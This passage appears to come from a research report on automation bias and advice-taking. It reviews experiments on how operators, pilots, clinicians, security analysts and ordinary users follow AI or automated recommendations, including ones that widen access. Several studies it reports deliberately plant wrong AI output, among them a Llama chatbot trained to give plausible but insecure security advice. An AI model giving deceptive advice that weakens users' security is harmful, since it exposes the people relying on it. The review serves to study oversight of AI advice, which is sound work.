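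Advice from a language model can nevertheless change a choice between two options. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice affected people's answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument. People may have firm habits about giving money but no settled view on an unfamiliar dilemma. An administrator choosing among hundreds of predefined roles is probably closer to the second case.

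### Expertise, difficulty and asking for advice

People who know more about a subject discount advice more, especially when it is far from their own answer. In Yaniv's second experiment, 48 participants received advice at three distances from their first estimates.

| Participants' knowledge | Near advice | Intermediate | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Low | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

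The knowledgeable group gave far advice about half the weight of near advice, while the other group weighted the two similarly. If the same holds for permissions, an administrator who knows Azure's roles would find it odd to be told that someone needs the Owner role to read a bill, but a newcomer might not realise that the advice is extreme. The Meta employee who asked for help on the forum may have been in the same position as the newcomer, though the reports don't cover how much that employee knew.

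The evidence on difficulty is less consistent. Bailey and colleagues found that when people had no special information about the adviser, they moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as sales forecasts, and 35% on questions with a definite answer. Fu and Hanaki expected students to rely more on advice about articles of mixed authorship, which should be harder to judge, but found no such effect.

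Uncertainty could either increase or decrease people's reliance on machine advice. It makes them want help, but they are less inclined to accept help from an algorithm when the question seems subjective. Decisions about access involve both a factual question, such as which role opens the billing page, and a judgement, such as whether the company should accept the extra risk of a broader role. An operator who accepts the chatbot's answer to the first may not notice that this has also settled the second.

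In most of these experiments, participants receive advice whether they want it or not. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) note this about the laboratory research in their review of 143 articles, *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. Bailey and colleagues found no difference between optional and imposed advice, but fewer than 5% of their studies looked at optional advice, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

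Kämmer and colleagues report that people seek more advice when a task is difficult, so those who ask are likely to be less sure of their own answer. An administrator who opens a chatbot has chosen to consult it, but a permission prompt appears to everyone running the agent, including people who would never have asked.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants varied widely in how often they obtained advice. In ten rounds, they could see the outside AI's forecast only by typing a code within a time limit. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it and three did so every time. Participants obtained the forecast in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 25% when it had ten. Much of that drop came from failed attempts, since they tried in 54% of rounds with the shorter code and 42% with the longer one. The longer codes came later, so boredom may also have contributed.

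### From estimates to permissions

People could accept most advice to expand permissions even if the average weight they give advice is 0.39. Someone estimating a number can move part of the way towards the advice, but someone asked to let a command run must approve or refuse, so even a modest influence can decide the outcome.

Suppose an operator's inclination to grant a request runs from 0 to 1, and the operator grants it if the inclination ends up above 0.5. Advice to grant counts as 1. With a starting inclination *s* and a weight of advice *w*, the final inclination is *s* + *w*(1 − *s*), so the operator grants the request when

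*s* > (0.5 − *w*) / (1 − *w*).

At a weight of 0.39, everyone who starts above 0.18 grants the request, including many who were fairly strongly against it. At Yaniv's 0.27, the threshold rises to 0.32. At 0.59, the weight Osaka students gave ChatGPT, nobody refuses. Real operators may not combine opinions in this way, and individual weights vary widely. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% were 0.3 or lower, but 22% were 0.7 or higher. Still, the calculation shows that the same weight on advice can change a numerical estimate only slightly and yet reverse a yes-or-no decision.

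Some permissions come in degrees, so an administrator who had Reader in mind and hears Owner recommended could settle on Contributor, which lies between them. Averaging makes sense for dates because errors in either direction are equally bad and tend to cancel. But Contributor is not a better estimate of what a finance clerk needs, and it lets the clerk delete resources.

Operators may also have no initial answer of their own. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2011) describes an experiment in which 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. Half knew the food and gave an estimate before seeing five other people's estimates. They kept their own number 52.5% of the time. The other half saw a letter instead of the food's name, and six estimates from people who knew what the food was. They adopted the first estimate on the list 12.3%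 of the time, and their final answers were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76 for the students who knew the food.

Having no opinion of their own helped those students because they had six estimates to combine. An operator with one AI recommendation has nothing to compare it with, and if the operator hasn't formed an opinion either, the egocentric discounting that normally limits an adviser's influence may be absent too. Requiring operators to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation might restore some resistance, but they would also discount good advice.

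The laboratory differs from the workplace in other ways. Participants are mostly students, their advisers are anonymous, and the only consequence is usually a small payment. They also decide quickly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people each completed 160 rounds in which they stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and stated their belief again. The median second answer came seven seconds into the round. That pace may resemble a developer clicking through permission prompts, but is less like an administrator deciding who should control a company's cloud account.

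The adviser in these experiments usually has nothing to gain either. Treffenstädt notes that in many of them the adviser is just a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier experiment. A coding agent that asks to run a command outside its sandbox would receive the access itself. An operator who thought of this might discount the request more heavily, as a buyer discounts a salesperson's opinion. But the agent is asking so that it can finish a job the operator assigned, and the operator may see the request as help. In the donation experiment, participants rated advisers as less manipulative the more the advisers agreed with them, whether the adviser was a person or a language model.

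## Automation bias experiments: when operators follow a wrong recommendation

In automation bias experiments, participants receive an automated recommendation that contradicts correct information available to them, and researchers count how many follow it anyway. An administrator who reads that a colleague needs the Owner role is in the same position, because they can check Azure's list of roles and see that Billing Reader would be enough. Participants in judge-advisor experiments have little besides their own first guess to compare with the advice.

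Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two errors. A commission error is doing what an automated system wrongly recommends, as when an administrator assigns the Owner role because a chatbot suggested it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it. Suppose a company's AI tool scans its sign-in policies every night and overlooks an exception that lets former employees log in. An administrator who sees a clean report and doesn't look at the policies makes an omission error.

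### Simulated flights

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, much of it by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

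Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes failed but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses works out to 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the instruments contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

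Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors, because the students underestimated its accuracy. They thought that about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false alert, even though researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described their decisions afterwards often remembered confirming signs that had never appeared, so an operator's report of having checked is weak evidence that they did.

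Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

People could make commission errors because they never check the other instruments, or because they check them and still believe the computer. Skitka tested this with a written scenario that gave 70 students both readings, so they didn't have to check. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students also read how reliable each source was, and chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01, and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. A version about an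 overheating car, with 69 other students, averaged −0.01.

Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to check. If so, showing Billing Reader beside the recommended Owner role, with what each allows, might prevent some bad grants that a link to the documentation would not. But the students with the written scenario had no joystick to operate and nothing else to watch.

### Attention, training and a second person

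In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) centred their explanation on this competition for attention. An operator with several tasks shifts attention from the automated task to those that need manual work. This causes no trouble while the automation is right, but when it is wrong, the operator may not look at the instrument that would reveal the mistake, or may look without taking in what it shows. This can lead to both omission and commission errors.

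They reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that practice, training and instructions don't prevent it. This is discouraging for companies that rely on experienced staff and a second reviewer.

Skitka's report includes a direct test of several remedies with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The average student or pair missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made a significant difference to either figure.

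Only one form of training helped. Students told they could check the aid followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those told they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, taught about automation bias itself, including the two errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. The drop from 64% to 43% is useful but leaves much of the problem unsolved. The training had no effect on omission errors.

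The result for pairs is relevant to the peer review that Amazon introduced after the Kiro incident, because a second person adds little protection if that person is busy and sees the same recommendation. Skitka's co-pilots had to work through 75 multiplication problems while they monitored the flight, so colleagues who review an access request when they aren't busy may do better.

### Wrong advice given to professionals

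Some researchers suspect that simulator studies with students overstate automation bias because the students have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine had online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, do tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs.

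According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but still classified only 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

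A pathology experiment produced a much lower figure, partly because of how the researchers counted. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among correct judgements that met wrong advice must be higher. The experts had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which few administrators do. Time pressure didn't change how often these reversals happened, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, a result that fits the attention account only in part.

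None of these suggestions came with a language model's fluent reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six fictitious cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The other half could consult ChatGPT recommendations in which researchers had inserted deliberate errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

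Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, assuming both groups did equally well on the rest. Physicians given the unaltered advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed advice.

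All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The course didn't make them immune to wrong recommendations, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap between the two groups is the benefit of good advice that the second group didn't get. Another experiment suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI.

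In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists, with 13.6 years of experience on average, 20 real cases each, and included a group without AI. The errors were GPT-4's own, and it made them in 20% to 35% of the cases, depending on the format of its answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in roughly 25% to 31% of assessments if they saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30% if they saw its step-by-step reasoning, and between 63% and 80% if they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without AI.

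Yet average accuracy didn't fall. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and the other two groups were about as accurate as those without it. Experienced specialists can evidently use AI that is wrong a quarter of the time without losing accuracy overall, even though they repeat some of its mistakes.

### Security analysts and the all-clear

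Security analysts' work is closer to decisions about access than doctors' diagnoses are. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern among the 25 security operations staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured over-reliance in 167 professional analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious and gives a verdict with a short justification.

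Each analyst classified 25 real emails. One group of 52 worked without the agent, another group of 56 saw its verdicts, and a third group saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted two errors for each analyst: a malicious email with a verdict of harmless and a harmless email with a verdict of malicious, each with a plausible justification. The analysts knew that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.

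| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, correctly | Agreed that it was harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly | Missed the threat | 17% | 46% |
| Malicious, correctly | Agreed that it was malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, wrongly | Raised a false alarm | 48% | 54% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. When the agent wrongly cleared a threat, the analysts' catch rate fell from 83% to 54%. When it wrongly raised an alarm, they did about as well as analysts without the agent.

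In the first two rows, analysts working without the agent judged 83% of the wrongly cleared threats and 35% of the correctly cleared emails to be malicious. With the agent, those figures fell to 54% and 14%, so the gap shrank only from 48 points to 40. The all-clear seems mainly to have made analysts less suspicious of every email it covered, and only slightly worse at telling threats from harmless emails.

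Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny, and that there is little point in having them review its "harmless" verdicts, which Microsoft's product already closes without review. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is more doubtful because analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught about half of the threats the agent had missed.

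For permission decisions, advice that a request is safe matters more than a warning. A prompt that describes a command as running the test suite, or a chatbot that calls a role the standard choice for billing, gives the operator a reason to be less careful. Trials in which system administrators receive deliberately excessive role recommendations are hard to find, so the phishing trial serves as a substitute, although no analyst in it changed anyone's access.

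### When checking is worth the trouble

Following an adviser that is usually right can be sensible, but calling this a bias assumes that people should have checked the advice. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, even counting their errors on the 12 events where the aid failed, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

Bono's trial strengthens the objection. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one point for identifying a harmless one. Each analyst's queue contained 20 emails that the agent had cleared, one of them wrongly. Someone who accepted all 20 verdicts unread would have scored 19 points on these emails, whereas at the rates in the table, analysts with the agent scored about 18.5 and analysts without it about 15.7. Accepting the verdicts unread would also have been quicker, and the pay scheme rewarded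 speed.

The ranking depends on how harmful a missed threat is. At the same rates, the unaided analysts' greater suspicion becomes the best policy once a missed threat is about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. The true ratio may well be higher for an email that could give an attacker an employee's password.

A similar calculation applies to permission-expanding advice. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are excessive, *d* the chance that a check reveals the excess, *L* the expected cost of a bad grant and *k* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

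*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a check takes three minutes of an administrator's time, worth $3, and reveals three-quarters of excessive recommendations.

| Share of recommendations that are excessive | Checking pays if a bad grant costs more than |
|---|---|
| 20% | $20 |
| 2% | $200 |
| 0.1% | $4,000 |

Most bad grants do no harm, so the cost of one is an average. If an unneeded Owner role has a one in 500 chance of leading to a $1 million loss, its expected cost is $2,000. The administrator should then check the advice of a chatbot that recommends too much access 2% of the time, but could reasonably skip the check if the rate were 0.1%. For a command that might read one unneeded file, a three-minute check would rarely be worthwhile at either rate.

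The objection therefore holds for many small requests but is weaker for broad ones. Broad recommendations are more likely than average to be excessive, and an operator can see that a recommended role is broad before deciding whether to check it. The right value of *e* for a recommended Owner role could be 20% or more even if the chatbot's overall rate is 2%. Operators are also likely to underestimate *e*, because excessive grants look like successes.

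The administrator spends the three minutes on the check, while the company bears any loss, so skipping it may be rational for the administrator but bad policy for the employer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and this difference in incentives may be one reason accountability matters.

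The objection doesn't excuse the simulator results either. The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate, so *k* was close to zero. The aid might have freed their attention for something more useful, but they kept the aircraft on target no better than students without it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to keep overseers aware of automation bias and let them disregard or override the output. It doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors. Skitka's training result suggests that awareness can reduce commission errors, but that many would remain.

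The Act originally applied this duty to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A chatbot that recommends cloud roles would usually fall outside the duty. The list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

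## Chatbots that advise ordinary users on security settings

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), Lit, Crowder and colleagues at the universities of Waterloo and Guelph gave 15 ordinary computer users a chatbot that sometimes recommended weaker security, and recorded whether they changed the settings of a working Windows computer. The study came close to directly testing permission-expanding advice, although its participants were not administrators.

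### Five tasks on a new laptop

The researchers told participants they were testing a new security chatbot. In the scenario, an employer had sent them a laptop for working from home and provided the chatbot to help them set it up. Participants read each task, asked the chatbot for advice and made the changes on a virtual machine, a full copy of Windows that they controlled through a web page. None was a security professional, though four were software engineers or developers.

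The chatbot ran on two versions of Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta. The researchers had trained one to give sound advice and the other to give bad advice with a plausible reason. Every participant used the sound version for the first three tasks and the bad version for the last two, without knowing about the switch. The order of the tasks varied, so both versions advised on every topic.

The table includes the bad advice and the number of participants who trusted the chatbot when they received it. Two of the 30 ratings are missing, and the researchers used participants' comments and actions to classify middling ratings as trust or distrust.

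| Task | Bad advice | Trusted the chatbot | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Set the network to private and open ports 20 and 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn the lock off or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

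The firewall and screen-lock advice exposed the laptop most directly. A port is a numbered channel through which other computers can connect. Ports 20 and 21 traditionally serve FTP, an old method of transferring files without encryption. The user in the task would need to send and receive text files, so opening these ports may have looked relevant. Turning off the screen lock lets anyone who walks past use the laptop. The antivirus advice fits the definition of permission-expanding advice least well, because its main risk is that the programs interfere with each other.

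### How many followed the bad advice

Eight of the 15 participants followed all of the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Counted by task, participants acted on bad advice in 16 of 30 cases, or 53%. (The two counts don't quite fit, since eight people following two pieces of advice and four following one would make 20 cases. The lower figure may leave out tasks that participants considered unfinished.)

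The remaining cases weren't all refusals. One participant would have followed the planted advice but misread the directions. Another asked only how two antivirus brands compared, so never received it. The catch rate was therefore probably below 47%. Nobody reported suspecting a deception, not even those who had rejected the advice.

Sound advice could seem less useful than bad advice on the firewall task. The chatbot that gave sound advice recommended leaving the firewall on and changing nothing, because the default settings suit most people. One participant found this unhelpful "because it didn't inform me of how to set it up". Four of its eight participants thought they had completed the task, compared with five of the six who had the chatbot that gave bad advice. One of those six felt that the extra rules were "secure and good for companies".

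Some participants pressed the chatbot that gave sound advice for specific rules. It gave examples, such as port 8080, and they created rules that were a security risk. Someone who has to configure a firewall expects to change something, and opening a port feels more like progress than leaving the defaults alone.

### Why familiar subjects drew more doubt

Participants doubted the bad chatbot most on encryption and the screen lock. They could see the danger without technical knowledge, because anyone can imagine a stranger reading an unlocked screen. Fewer people can picture what an open port does. The advice to run more than one antivirus program even sounded sensible, since two programs seem safer than one. Participants who knew that they should run only one were able to reject it.

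Passwords are an exception, because everybody uses them, yet participants were split over the advice. Most created passwords that were short or based on names or single words. Lit and colleagues suggest that people were used to different services having different rules, and so believed the chatbot's claim that long passwords are outdated.

Participants' distrust of the screen lock advice doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. Five of the eight who rated the supposedly sound chatbot distrusted its advice on this subject too. They had some reason to, because it had improvised delays of 30 minutes or more for convenience. One participant called a suggested 45 minutes "absurd" and ignored it. Another thought going from 5 minutes to 30 was a bit of a risk, but noted that this was the chatbot's general recommendation.

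### Following advice despite distrusting it

Distrust often didn't stop people from following the chatbot's advice. Five participants who gave it low ratings disregarded its advice, but four who gave it very low ratings followed it. One had never configured a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another disliked AI and wrote that a chatbot couldn't be trusted to help the average person secure a computer, but still opened ports 20 and 21. A third asked for better reasons for the password advice, didn't get any, and chose a password made from a person's name and a pet's name.

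This differs from what Skitka found in the flight simulator, where students mostly failed to look at gauges that would have exposed the error. These participants noticed something was wrong but had nothing to check the advice against, and they had a task to finish. Telling them to be more sceptical probably wouldn't have helped much, because they already were. A second source of information might have helped more, and Lit and colleagues recommend that company chatbots link to the company's own security policies.

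Trust also depended on whether the chatbot gave correct directions to a setting, although correct directions don't show that changing the setting is wise. One participant's rating rose after the chatbot recommended turning off the screen lock, apparently because it had described the right page in the Windows settings. Another participant tried to apply the firewall directions to an antivirus program and stopped trusting the chatbot completely when they didn't match. People can test directions immediately by following them, whereas an open port may cause no visible trouble for months. Lit and colleagues propose displaying advice and directions separately so that users judge each on its own, but they haven't tested this.

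### How far the result applies elsewhere

Several features of the experiment probably increased compliance. The task descriptions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, and the chatbot seemed to come from their employer. Participants had no internet access, so they couldn't look up what ports 20 and 21 do. The chatbot always gave sound advice first, so they had reason to trust it by the fourth task. They also knew that researchers were watching, and the laptop wasn't theirs. But an employee setting up a real work laptop may also feel obliged to follow the company's chatbot.

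The sample was also very small. Twelve of the 15 participants (80%) followed at least some bad advice, but the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 55% to 93%. The researchers excluded security professionals, so the result may not apply to professional administrators. Microsoft has separately tested how administrators respond to AI suggestions for access policies.

A field study from Carnegie Mellon University avoids some of these problems, but its assistant gave sound advice. Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh (2025), in *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?*, had 51 people ask a GPT-4 assistant their own security questions on ten days and report each evening whether they had followed the answers. They reported following 40% of ordinary answers and 51% of answers written to stress the risk of ignoring the advice. These rates are close to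 the 53% in the Waterloo experiment, but the comparison is weak because the field participants reported on their own behaviour, could put the advice off, and asked some questions only to meet a daily quota.

The harm people do by following chatbots' security advice depends on how often real chatbots give bad advice. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* that popular models gave outdated password guidance and neglected the risks of app permissions. In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions adapted from Reddit posts about privacy, safety and security. The answers earned 82% of the available points on average, but 14% of them scored below 65%. One common error was failing to warn that copying a file into an encrypted vault leaves the original where it was. Some of the poor answers were too cautious rather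 than insecure, such as advice to get rid of a device because of suspected malware.

The quality of the advice depends heavily on the model. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, put 270 questions from real users to five models. GPT 5.5 gave good answers to 98% of them and Llama 4 to 47%. Even good answers can differ in how much access they allow. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3.1 for recommended Linux file permissions, two highly rated answers gave the same defaults, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data.

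### Phone permissions and advice in both directions

The bad chatbot in the Waterloo experiment nearly always recommended less protection, whereas the AI system in a study at ETH Zurich more often recommended less access than the user had chosen. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues asked 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain to write a short statement of their privacy preferences. The participants then decided whether 14 popular apps should have access to resources such as the camera, contacts and location, making 14,682 decisions in all. GPT-4o read each person's statement, made its own decision in each case and gave a reason for it.

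Participants made their first decisions without help. In six scenarios, an app asked for access that the researchers considered excessive because it was unrelated to the app's purpose or to what the user was doing, or brought no apparent benefit. Participants refused only 55% of these requests, perhaps because they trusted well-known apps. In six other scenarios, the app needed the access to do what the user wanted, such as using the camera to take a picture, and participants refused 8% of the requests. GPT-4o did better on both, refusing about 87% of the excessive requests and about 1% of the necessary ones.

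The participants then reviewed 1,298 of the model's decisions, along with its reasons. In 611 of these cases, the model's decision on whether to allow access had differed from the participant's. After the review, participants agreed with the model in 49% of those 611 cases, but the rate depended heavily on whether agreeing meant switching to allowing access or to denying it.

| User's first answer | Model's answer | Cases | Agreed with the model | Disagreed | Not sure |
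|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 326 | 60% | 31% | 10% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Deny | Allow | 220 | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| All disagreements | | 611 | 49% | 42% | 9% |

People were thus more than twice as willing to accept advice to switch to denying access as advice to switch to allowing it. This may be because the people who first answered "deny" were more cautious in general, or surer of their answer, and not because advice to allow access is less persuasive.

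Participants' reasons for their verdicts also differed by direction. When they accepted a move towards denying access, 37% of their reasons were that the model had taken their personal preferences into account, and 34% were that it had taken into account how the app works. When they accepted a move towards allowing access, 22% of their reasons concerned preferences and 46% concerned the app. When they rejected a move towards allowing access, their most common complaint, at 54%, was that the model had ignored their preferences.

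Some participants seem to have changed their minds because the model's explanations included facts about the app that they didn't know or hadn't considered. But a false explanation might have worked just as well, since participants had no easy way to check it. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correct reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning. They also had no group that saw the model's decisions without reasons, so they can't tell how much the explanations added.

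The decisions were hypothetical too, and agreeing with a model in a survey takes less effort than changing a phone's settings. There is some evidence that participants' first answers were realistic, since in the study they granted 77% of the permissions they reported having granted on their own phones. But this doesn't show that they would have changed a real setting after reading the model's reasons.

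The same readiness to accept advice can therefore narrow or widen access, depending on what the adviser recommends. In the phone study, participants accepted 237 changes that narrowed access and 60 that widened it, partly because GPT-4o took the stricter position in 64% of the disagreements. Other models might have had a different effect. When given no information about the user, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six kinds of excessive request, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three.

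Adapting a model to its user can also make it more permissive. When Groschupp and colleagues gave a Mistral model each user's privacy statement, it allowed 8.8% of excessive requests against the user's own decision, up from 4.4% without the statement.

If people accept 61% of recommendations to narrow access and 27% of recommendations to widen it, as in the phone study, an adviser widens access on balance only if it is more permissive than the user in more than about 69% of their disagreements. A reasonably cautious model would stay well below that share. A compromised chatbot like the one in the Waterloo experiment would easily exceed it, and so might a chatbot that recommends the Owner role whenever someone needs to read a bill.

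## Microsoft's trial of AI suggestions for access policies

In a 2025 trial, Microsoft tested its Conditional Access optimization agent, which suggests changes to a company's sign-in rules, with professional access administrators. Those who saw the agent's suggestions were faster and more accurate than those who didn't. But their answers didn't change anyone's actual access, and the researchers didn't test whether the administrators would reject a bad suggestion.

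### How conditional access works

Administrators write conditional access policies in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins. Each policy specifies the users and applications it covers, conditions such as location or type of device, and whether to block the sign-in or impose extra requirements, such as further proof of identity. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an organisation that requires the staff who manage its accounts to use a login method that resists phishing, sign in from a device that meets its security standards, and deal with the risk if Entra flags their account.

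These policies add requirements, so anyone not covered by a policy can sign in without any extra check. Fernando (2026), in *Conditional Access Gaps and the App Back Door, with Brandon Colley*, interviews a consultant who has reviewed well over a thousand such policies. Administrators often misread them as firewall rules that "allow" certain sign-ins. Another recurring mistake is to keep an old exception that lets people in a particular office skip the second login step. Access therefore tends to widen when a user is left out, an exception is added or a policy is never written.

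The agent looks for these omissions. In Microsoft's training exercise *Explore the Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, it has found new users on four occasions who aren't covered by a policy that makes high-risk users change their passwords. Each finding comes with an "Apply suggestion" button.

Accepting a suggestion to bring more users under a policy tightens security for those users, but it can also give the administrator a new permission. According to Microsoft, the users go into a new group, which the administrator then owns. A group's owner can normally change its membership, so the administrator could later remove someone from the policy.

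### Four tasks for 162 administrators

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 identity administrators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Of these, 129 said they had more than three years' experience. The researchers randomly gave 79 of the 162 access to the agent's suggestions, while the other 83 worked without them. All participants worked in Entra on simulated data for a small organisation.

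Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the trial measured what the agent added to the help people already had. That help may have been considerable, since in an earlier Microsoft trial of an AI assistant, 25% of the group without the assistant used some other AI tool, mostly ChatGPT (Bono and Xu, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*).

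Participants in the 2025 trial received a $15 show-up fee and earned between $35 and $85 for finishing in good faith, depending on their speed percentile multiplied by their accuracy percentile. Checking a suggestion therefore raised a participant's pay only if it improved their accuracy ranking by more than the delay hurt their speed ranking.

In the first task, participants looked for two similar policies that the organisation could merge. In the second, they identified which policies from a standard list the organisation lacked. The list followed Zero Trust, an approach in which a company checks every request for access instead of trusting anyone already on its network. In the third, they planned how to gradually introduce a policy that blocks old login methods. In the fourth, they identified new users whom existing policies didn't cover and added them to the right policy. Each task was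 worth up to one point.

| Task | Average score without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two policies | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a phased rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total (out of 4) | 1.80 | 2.66 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and the total is 48% higher with the agent. An AI model graded the rollout plans, while the other three tasks had fixed answers.

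The scores for missing policies are on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × correct finds / (2 × correct finds + false alarms + misses).

Suppose an organisation lacks five policies, and an administrator names four, only two of which are really missing. With two correct finds, two false alarms and three misses, the score is 4 / (4 + 2 + 3) = 0.44, close to the average with the agent. An administrator who names eight policies, only one of them correctly, scores 2 / (2 + 7 + 4) = 0.15, the average without it. The real averages may have come from other mixtures of errors, but these examples show how poor both results were. The agent tripled the score, but administrators who used it still made many mistakes.

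F1 also gives false alarms and misses equal weight. A false alarm may lead to a redundant policy, while a miss can leave people signing in with only a password.

### The 43% time saving

Participants with the agent took 40.4 minutes on average and those without it took 61.9, a difference of 35%. The trial's headline figure is 43%, because Bono and colleagues estimated how long the group without the agent would have needed to reach the same accuracy. They fitted a straight line to that group's results,

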